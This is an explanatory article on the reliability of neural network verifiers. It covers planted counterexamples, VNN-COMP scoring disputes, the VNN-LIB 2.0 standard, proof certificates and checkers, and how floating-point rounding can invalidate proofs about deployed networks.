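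Hiding the points matters because most verifiers start with a quick attack and attempt a proof only if the attack fails. To check that the points were hidden, Zhou and colleagues attacked each finished network from 1,000 random starting positions, taking 5,000 steps from each, and then used a second collection of attacks. Of the 260 planted counterexamples, 206 stayed hidden, spread over 25 of the 26 networks. On two networks where they measured the distance from a planted counterexample to the nearest correctly classified point, it averaged less than 0.001, in regions that extended 0.2 or 0.5 in each direction.

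Any verifier that "proves" one of these 206 properties is wrong. Zhou and colleagues tested four verifiers with a limit of 100 seconds per instance. They ran two of them in two modes, which divide a hard problem into cases either by the state of individual neurons or by ranges of the input. Converted from percentages into counts, the results were:

| Verifier | False proofs | Hidden counterexamples in networks it supports |
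|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, dividing by neurons | 10 | 206 |
| α,β-CROWN, dividing by inputs | 7 | 206 |
| NeuralSAT, dividing by neurons | 10 | 206 |
| NeuralSAT, dividing by inputs | 4 | 206 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | 206 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | 186 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 186 |

PyRAT's clean record is weaker evidence of soundness than it looks. PyRAT didn't find any of the counterexamples either, so it gave no verdict on any of the 186 instances and couldn't have given a wrong one.

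The false proofs from α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT all involved networks with an average-pooling layer, which slides a small window across an image and replaces the values it covers with their average. Both verifiers relied on the auto_LiRPA library, which calculated bounds as if the window always moved by its own width. In these networks it didn't, so the bounds were wrong, and the library gave no warning. An outsider who used NeuralSAT to double-check α,β-CROWN could therefore have got the same wrong answer twice. Agreement between verifiers is much better evidence if they don't share code, and an outsider can't tell from their names whether they do.

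The developers of auto_LiRPA fixed the bug using the test cases, and both verifiers adopted the fix. The 29 false proofs from Marabou involved the two vision transformers and one other network. Marabou's developers again suspected the connection to Gurobi, but nobody had found the exact cause when Zhou and colleagues published.

VNN-COMP has since added a version of SoundnessBench to its benchmarks. In the 2025 edition, every instance had a counterexample, and the public description said so. A developer who knew that could stop a tool from answering "proved" on this benchmark without fixing any bugs. The 2026 description says only that some instances have hidden counterexamples, which is closer to the original design. Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, turns 100 logic puzzles with known solutions into networks. In both 2025 and 2026, however, the organisers listed scoring against known answers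 as something they had yet to explore.

### One input, two machines

While preparing the 2025 results, the organisers found that even a counterexample doesn't always settle a disagreement. Wu (2025) told participants in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* that some inputs violated a property on one machine but not on another. Different hardware can round differently, so the same network may produce slightly different scores.

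Suppose that a verifier finds an altered image of a 7 for which the digit 1 wins by 0.0000002. On the organisers' machine, 1 loses by 0.0000003. Under a strict rule this image is not a counterexample, but if the organisers allow a tolerance of one millionth (1e-6), it is. Kaulen and colleagues published the results under both rules:

| Tool | Wrong results, no tolerance | Wrong results, 1e-6 | Score, no tolerance | Score, 1e-6 |
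|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1,566.9 | 1,600.0 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 1,430.2 | 1,360.1 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 1,228.4 | 1,218.5 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 987.2 | 954.6 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 796.4 | 697.3 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 740.3 | 740.8 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 593.3 | 529.0 |

The only change in the ranking was that nnenum overtook NNV for fifth place.

The tools' answers were the same in both sets, but the organisers changed their test for a valid counterexample. One valid counterexample decides an instance for every tool, so each additional one the organisers accepted turned any "proved" answer on that instance into an error. SobolBox's count of proofs fell by 382, from 1,122 to 740, and its errors rose by 382. For each of the other four tools whose errors increased, the fall in proofs also equalled the rise in errors. No tool's count of violations changed, which suggests that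 under the strict rule the organisers had credited both the borderline violations and the proofs that contradicted them.

SobolBox was affected most, probably because a tool that relies on sampling can easily miss a violation this small. But its 382 extra errors lowered its score by only 64 points, presumably because its score on any one benchmark couldn't fall below zero.

Neither set of results is definitive. Under the strict rule, the verdict depends on which machine the organisers use. As Ladner and colleagues point out, the tolerant rule changes the question, because a property can hold exactly as written and fail once the organisers relax it. A verifier that had correctly proved the original property would then lose 150 points. The tolerant rule added 433 errors across the five tools, but readers can't tell from the published totals how many of those proofs were wrong.

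### The 2026 rules and results

For 2026 the organisers stopped letting borderline counterexamples refute proofs. A counterexample's input must now satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers run the network on that input with fixed software, including ONNX Runtime 1.26.0, and always on the CPU. If the output violates the property exactly, the tool that found the counterexample earns ten points and any contrary proof counts as wrong. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earns ten points, but the counterexample does not refute any proof.

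This is fairer to the competitors, but an outsider may now see one tool rewarded for proving a property and another for showing that the same property is violated. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the rule makes borderline verdicts reproducible within the competition but not independent of the software. The hardware is not completely fixed either, because the organisers use the processor of whichever machine type the team chose.

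Thirteen tools took part. α,β-CROWN won the main track with 2,344 out of a possible 2,400 points and one wrong result. Agate had 955 wrong results, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox 2 and CORA 1. These totals include both false proofs and violations reported without a valid counterexample. Agate's developer attributed its poor performance partly to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples, so its 955 wrong results may be weak evidence about the reliability of its proofs. An outsider would have to check NeuralSAT's 94 wrong results individually to find out how many were false proofs.

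Vibecheck came second, with 2,278.6 points. Researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, and it beat verifiers that teams had developed over many years. The organisers recorded no wrong results for it, which means that no competitor produced an exact counterexample to any of its 1,947 proofs.

### What VNN-LIB 2.0 settles

Tools can also disagree because they read the specification differently. In 2023 the organisers traced NeuralSAT's penalties to constraints it had parsed incorrectly. The first version of VNN-LIB had no precise grammar, so each team wrote its own parser, and these parsers accepted slightly different variants.

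*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) identifies three further faults in the language. A file could describe only one network with one input and one output, so anyone comparing two networks had to merge them first and verify a different file from the ones in use. The language also had no way to state whether a verifier should assume rounded or exact numbers, and verifiers often assume exact ones. Finally, the language did not define the mathematical problem that a file stood for, so nobody could prove that a verifier handled the language correctly.

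Version 2.0 addresses all four. It has a formal grammar, allows several networks in one file, requires a declared number type, and defines what each statement means. Roy and colleagues wrote the definitions in Agda, a language for computer-checked proofs, to make sure they were consistent. The new version came out in December 2025, according to vnn-list, the field's mailing list. By the 2026 competition, every benchmark in the main track had a version 2.0 specification, though tools went back to the old specification when they couldn't read something in the new one.

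The new standard would not have resolved the 2025 dispute, however, because the meaning of a specification depends on what the network computes, and ONNX does not formally define that. A working group began writing a formal definition for part of ONNX in 2024 but had announced no release date by 2026. Roy and colleagues designed their standard so that a definition can be added for each ONNX version. Without one, two verifiers can interpret a specification the same way and still compute outputs that differ in the seventh decimal place.

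Roy and colleagues stress that every result should come with its ONNX and VNN-LIB versions, which people sometimes leave out. A VNN-LIB 2.0 file deliberately does not name the network it applies to, so that developers can re-export a network without rewriting the specification. A checker therefore also needs to know which network file the organisers paired with it.

### What a re-check would take

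Most of the material for a re-run of VNN-COMP 2026 is public.

| Item | What is available | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| System | 553 ONNX networks | Some are simplified or merged versions of the networks in real use |
| Specification | VNN-LIB files, mostly in both versions | A tool may have read the older version |
| Evidence | Every tool's verdicts and the scoring scripts | Nothing supports a "proved" verdict |
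| Tool | Usually a code repository and a commit identifier | Some identifiers look out of date, and PyRAT's source is closed |
| Environment | The type of cloud machine, and the software for replaying counterexamples | Other hardware may round differently |
| Assumptions | Each team's description of its method | Not every "proved" verdict takes account of rounding |
| Means | Installation scripts and the evaluation platform | Several tools need commercial licences |

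A commit identifier specifies one exact state of a program's source code, but several of the printed ones are doubtful. NeuralSAT has the same identifier in 2025 and 2026, and CORA has the same one in 2024 and 2025, although its team described different methods in those years. Marabou has the same one in 2023 and 2024, but when Zhou and colleagues tested the versions from those two years, one gave ten false proofs on a network where the other gave none. Marabou's identifier is therefore probably wrong for at least one of those years, and an outsider who relied on it for that year would test the wrong version.

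The α,β-CROWN team avoids this problem by keeping a separate repository for each competition. It tells people to use that code only to reproduce the results and the main version for everything else. A company that follows this advice will run a different program from the one that won.

The verifiers' settings also matter. Some teams adjust their tools for each benchmark, and NNV, for instance, chooses its method according to the network's size and type. Hardware can also affect the guarantee. PyRAT's developers say its proofs account for rounding errors when it runs on an ordinary processor, but in 2026 they entered it on a machine with a graphics card, which PyRAT can also use.

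That machine, Amazon's g5.8xlarge, has 32 virtual processors, 128 gigabytes of memory and an A10G graphics card, and anyone can rent one. Licences may be a bigger obstacle. α,β-CROWN needs a Gurobi licence for some benchmarks, while CORA and NNV need a MATLAB licence. PyRAT is free only for academic research, so a regulator or a customer might have to negotiate a licence.

Re-running one tool on a single machine would take about six days at most, because the time limits for all 3,618 instances add up to 147.5 hours. SV-COMP, by comparison, used nine years of processor time. In 2026 the organisers released their evaluation platform, which anyone can install on their own server. An outside re-run would be useful because six of the nine organisers also belonged to teams with tools in the competition. Competing teams do check one another, as the α,β-CROWN team did with Marabou, but this scrutiny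 comes only from participants.

Re-running a verifier would still reproduce any bug in it, and the VNN-COMP organisers do not ask for the certificates that could expose such a bug. In 2025 and 2026, they said that requiring certificates for "proved" answers was a longer-term goal.

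## Certificates for neural network proofs: the PICID verifier

PICID, a verifier that extends Marabou, writes a certificate for most of its "proved" answers, which is evidence that VNN-COMP does not require. Its developers, Isac and colleagues, report that more than 99% of the certificates were valid. However, they have so far tested the method only on networks of up to about a thousand neurons, and a certificate does not cover every step between the network and the verdict.

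### A certificate for a two-neuron network

Isac and colleagues explain the method with a network that has three inputs, i1, i2 and i3, each between 0 and 1. It has two neurons, each of which adds up its weighted inputs and applies ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into 0. The output is the second neuron's value minus the first's:

o = ReLU(2·i2 + i3) − ReLU(i1 − i2)

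The claim is that o is always greater than −2. A person can see this is true because the second neuron's value is never negative and the first's is never more than 1, so o is at least −1. A verifier needs a method that also works for hundreds of neurons. The verifier assumes that some input gives o ≤ −2 and looks for a contradiction.

First, it turns the network into equations. Let b1 and b2 be the neurons' values before ReLU, f1 and f2 the values after it, and a1 and a2 the amounts by which ReLU raised them:

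```
E1:  i1 − i2 − b1 = 0
E2:  2·i2 + i3 − b2 = 0
E3:  f2 − f1 − o = 0
E4:  f1 − b1 − a1 = 0
E5:  f2 − b2 − a2 = 0
```

The inputs lie between 0 and 1, f1, f2, a1 and a2 are at least 0, and o is at most −2.

These equations do not yet fully express ReLU, so the verifier splits the problem into two cases. Either the first neuron is active, meaning b1 is at least 0 and ReLU leaves it unchanged (a1 = 0), or the neuron is inactive and f1 = 0.

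In the active case, multiply the five equations by 1, −1, −1, −1 and 1 and add them up. All the b's and f's cancel, leaving:

i1 − 3·i2 − i3 + a1 − a2 + o = 0

The left side is at most 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 − 0 − 2 = −1, so it can't equal 0. Therefore no input in this case gives o ≤ −2.

The inactive case uses only E3. Multiplying it by −1 gives −f2 + f1 + o = 0. Since f2 is at least 0, f1 is 0 and o is at most −2, the left side is at most −2, which is another contradiction. The first neuron must be either active or inactive, so the claim holds.

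The certificate consists of the split and two lists of multipliers, (1, −1, −1, −1, 1) and (0, 0, −1, 0, 0). An outsider can check it by hand without knowing how the verifier found the multipliers. If a bug had changed the fourth multiplier in the first list to 1, b1 and f1 would no longer cancel and the upper bound would no longer be negative. The checker would then reject the certificate, which would leave the claim unproved but would not show that it is false.

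### The rule behind the multipliers

Suitable multipliers exist whenever a case has no solution. This follows from a variant of Farkas' lemma, a theorem about systems of linear equations. Write the equations as Ax = 0, where x lists the variables, and let l and u be their lower and upper bounds. Any list of multipliers w combines the equations into a single sum, c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ. The equations have no solution within the bounds if and only if some w satisfies

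Σ(cⱼ > 0) cⱼuⱼ + Σ(cⱼ < 0) cⱼlⱼ < 0

The sum is largest when every variable with a positive coefficient is at its upper bound and every variable with a negative coefficient is at its lower bound. The equations require the sum to equal zero, so they have no solution within these bounds if its largest value is below zero. The verifier gets w as a by-product of trying to solve the equations, and the checker only has to multiply, add and compare.

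Proofs about large networks need many cases, because each neuron that the verifier splits on can double the number. Splitting on n neurons could therefore require up to 2ⁿ lists of multipliers. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), which introduced this kind of certificate, explains that there is probably no general way to avoid this growth. A violation always has a short proof, the counterexample. If every true claim also had a short proof, that would settle an open question in computer science by showing that NP = coNP, which most experts doubt.

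Verifiers avoid many splits by proving narrower bounds first. In the example, E2 implies that b2 = 2·i2 + i3, which is never negative, so the second neuron is always active and needs no split. The certificate records this result as a lemma with its own multipliers, (0, −1, 0, 0, 0).

### How PICID builds a certificate

PICID first uses Marabou's code to turn the network and the property into equations like E1 to E5. CaDiCaL, a SAT solver, then searches for combinations of true and false that satisfy a set of logical rules, where "true" means that a neuron is active. Marabou tests whether the equations have a solution under the values CaDiCaL has assigned.

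When the constraints contradict each other, PICID identifies which choices the contradiction depended on. In the example's active case, it depended only on the choice that the first neuron is active, so PICID adds the rule that it is not. In a larger network, PICID might find that neurons 12 and 40 can't both be active, whatever the other neurons do. CaDiCaL then skips every remaining case in which both are active, so the multipliers also speed up the search.

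PICID writes the certificate in Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers, which are general-purpose programs that combine logic with arithmetic. An Alethe file lists the assumptions and then the steps, each with the rule that justifies it, and ends with a contradiction. The certificate for the two-neuron network is about 50 lines long.

Carcara, a proof checker by researchers outside the PICID team, then checks the file. It has much less code than PICID and calculates with exact numbers, so rounding errors can't affect its results. Nobody has proved Carcara itself correct, but a sceptical outsider can translate Alethe proofs into the language of Isabelle/HOL, an established system for computer-checked mathematics, and check them again there.

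Marabou rounds its numbers, so PICID tests each list of multipliers before adding it to the certificate. If a list fails the test, PICID leaves a "hole", a step marked as unproved. Carcara can check everything else and report that the certificate has holes.

### What the checker accepted

Isac and colleagues tested PICID on four groups of problems from VNN-COMP. They allowed 30 or 90 minutes per problem, depending on the group. These are the results for its "proved" answers when it ran on 16 processor cores:

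| Benchmark | Neurons per network | "Proved" answers | Accepted | With holes | Rejected | Check ran out of time or memory | No certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 300 | 110 | 98 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| CERSYVE (control systems) | 64–198 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| SafeNLP (language) | 128 | 263 | 216 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 46 |
| MNIST_FC (handwritten digits) | 512–1,024 | 215 | 207 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
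| Total | | 598 | 527 | 3 | 2 | 12 | 54 |

Carcara finished checking 532 certificates and accepted 527, which matches the figure of more than 99%. Those 527 make up 88% of all "proved" answers. The largest group without an accepted certificate is the 54 problems that PICID solved during preprocessing, before it begins recording a proof. The digit figures also need careful reading. PICID can't yet handle a property with several alternatives, so the researchers split each one into nine problems, and the original property holds only if all nine do.

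PICID gave one wrong "proved" answer, on a CERSYVE problem where Marabou found a violation. The holes in PICID's certificate marked the parts of the search that it might have decided incorrectly, possibly because of rounding. They did not identify the exact error, but anyone who required a certificate without holes would have rejected the answer. Carcara rejected the certificates for two other CERSYVE problems. In total, 4 of the 10 CERSYVE certificates had holes or failed the check, so the 99% figure may be a poor guide to networks with similarly delicate arithmetic.

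In single-core runs where Marabou also wrote Alethe certificates, PICID took less than half as long as Marabou on the problems that both proved, and as little as a fifth as long. cvc5, a general SMT solver that can write Alethe proofs, solved none of the ACAS Xu problems within two hours.

The comparison with NeuralSAT, another verifier that can produce certificates, covers only the ACAS Xu problems. NeuralSAT proved 135 of them in an average of 76 seconds, whereas PICID proved 110 in an average of 618 seconds. However, 98 of PICID's 110 results were confirmed, while NeuralSAT's checker confirmed only 58 of its 135. Of the other 77, NeuralSAT produced no certificate for 55, and its checker ran out of time or memory on 22.

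Checking can also take longer than proving. Carcara took an average of 1,014 seconds to check each ACAS Xu certificate from the 16-core version, though Carcara itself used only one core. An outsider may therefore save little time by checking such a certificate instead of running a verifier.

### How much to trust the checker

*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) sets two conditions for a useful proof checker. The checker must be much simpler than the verifier, and there must be strong guarantees that its own code is correct. Marabou's original checker met only the first condition. It is C++ code within Marabou and rounds numbers much as the verifier does.

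Desmartin, Isac and colleagues addressed the second condition in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*. Imandra is both a programming language and a theorem prover, so they could write the checker and prove it correct in the same language. Their theorem states that if the checker accepts a certificate, the equations and ReLU constraints have no solution. They did not need the other half of Farkas' lemma, which says that a certificate exists whenever a linear system has no solution, because a missing certificate can't cause the checker to accept a false claim.

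The Imandra checker uses exact numbers, which makes it slower. On two benchmarks, it took on average between 4.56 and 4.76 times as long as Marabou's original verification and checking. Isac and colleagues add that it does not support some basic optimisations that verifiers use, which restricts it to small networks. They know of no other formally verified checker for neural network proofs.

In *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer gave up some of this assurance to support more verifiers. Their certificates list the cases that the verifier ruled out, such as "neuron 4 on, neuron 2 off", but contain no multipliers. The checker therefore has to solve an optimisation problem for each case to confirm that no violation exists. Many verifiers already split problems this way, so the researchers could add certificates to α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou.

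Tests of the format covered 400 problems with networks of up to 3,920 neurons. The checker confirmed 93.7% of the proofs from one verifier and 99.4% from another. On 54 problems that Marabou had solved, the new checker's slowest check took 38 seconds, compared with 785 for Marabou's own checker. But the new checker is fast because it uses an optimisation program that rounds its numbers. A program of this kind probably led Marabou to report 200 unsound proofs in 2023. A certificate that passes is therefore evidence that the verifier and the checker agree, but they may share a weakness.

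| Checker | What the certificate contains | Arithmetic | Has anyone proved the checker correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou's own | Cases, lemmas and multipliers | Rounded | No |
| Carcara | The same, with every logical step written out | Exact | No |
| Imandra checker | Cases and multipliers | Exact | Yes |
| Duong and colleagues' | Cases only | Rounded | No |

### Making certificates smaller

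Detailed certificates can be very large. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025), the average certificate for an ACAS Xu problem had 302,021 lists of multipliers before minimization. Each list has one entry per equation. A network with 300 neurons and five outputs has 605 equations in this encoding, so the certificate could contain about 183 million numbers, though many may be zero.

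Much of this is unnecessary, because the verifier records every lemma when it proves it, whether or not the lemma turns out to be useful. The first remedy is to work backwards from each contradiction and keep only the lemmas used to derive it. In the two-neuron example, the lemma that the second neuron is always active gives a2 an upper bound of 0. The active case used only the lower bound of a2, and the inactive case did not use a2 at all, so the lemma can be removed.

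The second remedy works because a total only has to be below zero. If the total is −2 and one lemma lowers it by 1, the total without that lemma is −1, which is still below zero. The verifier can therefore drop the lemma, along with any others needed only to prove it.

With both remedies, the average ACAS Xu certificate shrank to about 53,000 lists, and the average time to check it fell from 66 seconds to about 8. Across six groups of problems, certificates became 37% to 82% smaller. Verification took up to 20% longer because of the extra analysis.

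The smaller certificates also let the verifier solve more problems. Without the remedies, it ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu problems and proved 82. With the first remedy alone, it never ran out of memory and proved 107. Adding the second made the certificates even smaller, but the verifier then proved only 96 or 104, depending on the variant. PICID uses a version of the same analysis to decide which lemmas to write down.

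### What a certificate does not cover

Carcara checks a PICID certificate against the equations that describe the network. These equations contain the network's weights, so a developer who publishes the equations more or less publishes the network.

An outsider still has to trust that PICID's equations correctly describe the network, because a bug in its preprocessing could produce a valid proof about a slightly different network. To rule this out, an outsider would have to derive the equations independently from the network file and show that the two sets agree.

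The ONNX file may not match the network the developer trained. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the conversion to ONNX as largely manual and unverified. A certificate for the converted network therefore does not establish that the original has the same property. The certificate also assumes exact arithmetic, whereas the network in use rounds its results.

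The specification can be wrong too. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no input that the network receives as 1 or 0. Checking the two values as separate cases soon takes too much computation when there are many such inputs, so people usually have the verifier cover every number in between as well. A proof over this wider range is still valid for 0 and 1, but the verifier may report a violation at a value such as 0.97, which no real input can have.

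Even with the right equations and specification, a certificate about the network may be only part of a safety argument. Komendantskaya describes a car whose neural network controls the braking as it approaches the car in front. A verifier can prove that the network brakes at least as hard as a simpler controller whenever the gap is longer than the stopping distance. The safety argument also needs a proof that this remains true once the network's inputs and outputs, which lie between −1 and 1, are converted into real distances and speeds, and another that braking this hard prevents a collision. A certificate like PICID's would cover only the first proof.

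### Why most competition tools produce no certificates

In principle, researchers could prove the verifier itself correct, which would make certificates unnecessary. Komendantskaya considers this close to infeasible for a mature verifier, and Duong and colleagues say such tools have more than 20,000 lines of code. Isac and colleagues mention one verifier, Rocq-NN-Roll, that its developers proved correct, but it handles only a few neurons.

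Certificates are more practical, but they are hard to combine with the methods that make the leading verifiers fast. Many of these verifiers estimate ranges for whole layers at once instead of solving the equations exactly. PICID leaves such methods out because their reasoning is hard to write as a detailed proof. It also supports only ReLU, while many modern networks use other activation functions. The largest network in its tests had 1,024 neurons and was far smaller than the largest at VNN-COMP.

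Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, point out that verifiers often have to switch off optimisations when they record a proof. One of these is abstraction, in which the verifier merges similar neurons into a smaller network and adds a margin to cover the error. They propose a two-part certificate for proofs that use abstraction. The first part would prove the property for the smaller network, and the second would prove that the property then holds for the original. They expect this to make certificates smaller, but had not tested it when they published.

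Some of the obstacles come from incentives. Duong and colleagues added certificates, though less detailed ones, even to α,β-CROWN, but a team that enters the competition gains nothing by producing certificates. Marabou took 1.18 to 1.6 times as long on the problems it proved when it wrote certificates in Alethe instead of its own format. With a fixed time limit for each problem, a slower tool will probably solve fewer of them and score lower. SV-COMP's rule on confirmed witnesses, by contrast, gives its teams an incentive to produce witnesses.

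## Proved on paper, run on hardware: neural networks after deployment

PICID's certificates leave out rounding, which can make a deployed network's output depend on the processor, the software, and even the order in which the program adds numbers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that none of the leading verifiers they know of can guarantee what a deployed network will do. To show this, they built networks that verifiers prove safe but that misbehave on some machines.

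### One sum, two answers

Computers usually store numbers that aren't whole, or are very large, in floating point. This format keeps a fixed number of binary digits, much as scientific notation keeps a fixed number of decimal ones. Double precision keeps 53. Near 10^16 (written 1e16 in code), neighbouring double-precision numbers are 2 apart, so a computer that adds 1 to 10^16 has to round the result back to 10^16. This makes the order of a sum important:

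```
(1e16 + 1) − 1e16 = 0
(1e16 − 1e16) + 1 = 1
```

Single precision, the default in the most common machine-learning libraries, keeps only 24 binary digits. There the same thing happens at about 17 million.

A neuron may have to add thousands of products, and adding them one at a time would be slow. Libraries therefore keep several running totals and combine them at the end. *A Second-Moment Theory for Floating-Point Reduction Trees* (2026) reports that on one Apple computer, the NumPy library uses eight running totals within each block of 128 numbers, so it adds the first number to the ninth, not the second. A graphics card may split the same sum across thousands of parallel lanes. The split can also depend on how many requests the program handles at once. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) identifies this dependence as the main reason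 a language model's answer to the same prompt varies.

Two machines that add numbers in the same order can still get different results. To calculate a × b + c, some programs round after the multiplication and again after the addition, while others use a "fused" instruction that rounds only once. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) also reports that Apple's graphics processors replace extremely small numbers with zero, whereas NVIDIA's keep them by default.

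Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023) compared neural network inference on 75 platforms in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*. On ordinary processors, most of the differences came from instructions that handle several numbers at once. On graphics cards, they came from the software choosing its algorithm while it ran. The researchers also searched for an image very close to the borderline between two labels, and found one that two Intel processors labelled "shirt", with a confidence of 0.50000011, and an AMD processor labelled "coat".

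Such label changes seem rare for ordinary images. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra, 2026) reports a test of a small image classifier on a Raspberry Pi in which only the software that does the arithmetic was switched. The scores changed for all 1,000 test images, but none of the predicted labels did. But a verifier also has to cover borderline inputs, which is why some counterexamples at VNN-COMP 2025 worked on one machine and not on another.

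### Two kinds of soundness

A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the output the network would produce in exact arithmetic, despite the verifier's own rounding. It is practically sound if its bounds always contain the deployed program's output, even when the order of operations changes between runs.

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) had already shown that verifiers that ignore rounding produce false claims, even about a network that nobody has tampered with. A common remedy is interval arithmetic. The verifier replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, and after each step it rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up. The method is sound in theory because the exact answer always lies between the bounds.

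Szász and colleagues prove that it is not practically sound. Their example is the sum of 1, 1 and 2^53, where 2^53 is the point at which double-precision numbers start to be 2 apart:

| Order | Interval bounds | Output of a program that uses this order |
|---|---|---|
| (2^53 + 1) + 1 | 2^53 to 2^53 + 4 | 2^53 |
| (1 + 1) + 2^53 | exactly 2^53 + 2 | 2^53 + 2 |

A verifier that adds in the second order never rounds, so its lower and upper bounds are both 2^53 + 2, the correct answer. A deployed program that adds in the first order outputs 2^53, which is outside those bounds. If the specification required the sum to be greater than 2^53, the verifier would prove a property that the program violates.

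The bounds in each row contain that row's output. Interval arithmetic therefore covers a program that performs the same operations as the verifier, in the same order and precision, but an outsider can seldom tell whether a deployed program does this. Trying every order soon becomes impossible, because there are three ways to group three numbers and 34,459,425 ways to group ten. Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness is much harder to compute than theoretical soundness. According to Szász's 2026 slides for the car-parts manufacturer Continental, the team had since built two verifiers that can handle any order but had not yet published them.

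### Networks with a hidden switch

The sum at the start of this section could serve as a switch inside a network. A neuron that computes 10^16 + 1 − 10^16 outputs 0 on a machine that adds from left to right, and 1 on a machine that cancels the two large numbers first. Other weights could keep the classifier's answer the same when the neuron outputs 1 and change it when the neuron outputs 0. Replacing 10^16 with 2^24 would make the switch depend on precision, since adding from left to right would give 0 in single precision and 1 in double. A verifier that calculates exactly, or in another order, would analyse only the harmless version of the network.

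Szász and colleagues planted both order and precision switches in image classifiers, then ran several well-known verifiers on them, using 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic and eight computing environments. Each verifier gave false proofs for between 94 and 97 of 100 test images. The numbers are so high because the switch responds to the machine rather than the image, so once it is on, it can affect nearly every image.

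The researchers built these networks to fool verifiers, so the experiment does not measure how often rounding invalidates proofs about ordinary networks. They also concede that the planted weights would be quite obvious to anyone who looked for them. One of their order switches did not come on in any of the eight environments.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, provides better evidence about ordinary networks. Murray tested three image classifiers with a certifier, a fast kind of verifier, that calculates exactly and has been formally proved correct. For each certified test image, Murray searched within the usual limits for an altered image that the network, running in single precision, would classify differently, and found none. Murray could refute the certifier only on specially constructed images, with changes no larger than about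 two millionths. This is reassuring, but all three classifiers had been trained to resist small changes, and other networks may have less room for error.

Murray then added a million to the value of every neuron in the digit classifier's last hidden layer and corrected for it in the next layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost perfectly cancel, but in floating point they leave large rounding errors. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. The same change produced at least 204 and 370 false certificates on the other two classifiers, or 2.5% and 7.9% of those issued.

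Rounding is probably a small risk when the developer is honest, but a serious one when the developer has a reason to cheat. A certifier that assumes exact arithmetic can't distinguish these cases.

### Verifying the deployed program

One option is to verify the code that runs, using software verifiers like those in SV-COMP, which can reason about rounded numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows why this could help. SoftSign, a function used in some networks, divides x by |x| + 1. In exact arithmetic its output never falls as x rises, but in single precision an input of 15 gives 0.9375 and an input of about 15.000003 gives 0.93749994. A verifier that assumed exact arithmetic could therefore prove that the output never falls, even though it does when the code runs.

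Software verifiers are not yet good enough to check neural network code. Manino and colleagues wrote 912 test programs with known answers, ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters, and ran eight verifiers on them. On average, the verifiers gave the correct answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%, so roughly one in five of the verdicts they reached was wrong. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

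An outsider would also need the source code, because ONNX files leave out too many implementation details. Even the source code may not be enough, since functions such as the hyperbolic tangent can return slightly different values in different maths libraries.

### Fixing the order of operations

Developers can instead make every machine do the same arithmetic. Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn did this to train a 1.6-billion-parameter language model, so anyone can replay a training step on their own computer and get identical results. Their library always adds numbers in the same order and never uses fused instructions. It also turns extremely small numbers into zero on every machine, because Apple's graphics processors do so anyway.

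On the full cluster, training was about five times slower than with ordinary optimised software. On one machine with eight graphics cards, a 16-bit version was twelve times slower. Fixing the order of calculations only when running a finished model may cause less of a slowdown. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that matrix multiplication loses about 20% of its speed when the code keeps the same order regardless of the number of requests.

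A fixed order may not be enough if customers use chips from different manufacturers, because these chips round low-precision intermediate results differently (*CertiSum*, 2026). Adding the numbers exactly and rounding only once would remove the problem, but earlier methods of doing this were up to 16 times slower. *CertiSum* introduces a method meant to avoid most of this slowdown. In the paper's tests, training with this method was bit-for-bit identical on AMD and NVIDIA hardware.

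Another option is to use whole numbers, which a computer can add exactly in any order as long as the total fits. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra converted two standard image classifiers to 8-bit integers and ran them on two Raspberry Pi models that use different instructions. For each classifier, the two devices gave identical outputs on all 500 images tested. The same approach can fail on Intel-type processors, where one instruction caps intermediate totals at the largest 16-bit number. Converting a network also changes it, so a proof about the original would not apply to the integer version.

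Fixing the order of floating-point operations makes runs produce the same output, but that output can still fall outside the verifier's bounds. To prevent this, the verifier has to account for rounding in the same order.

### Leaving room for rounding

Murray's own reply is to demand a larger safety margin. The original certifier looks at how far the winning score is ahead of each rival. It certifies an image if that lead is greater than L × ε, where ε is the largest permitted change to the image and L is the most that the lead can shrink per unit of change. Murray's version requires

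lead > L × ε + E

where E is an upper limit on the effect of rounding, both for the original image and for every permitted alteration of it.

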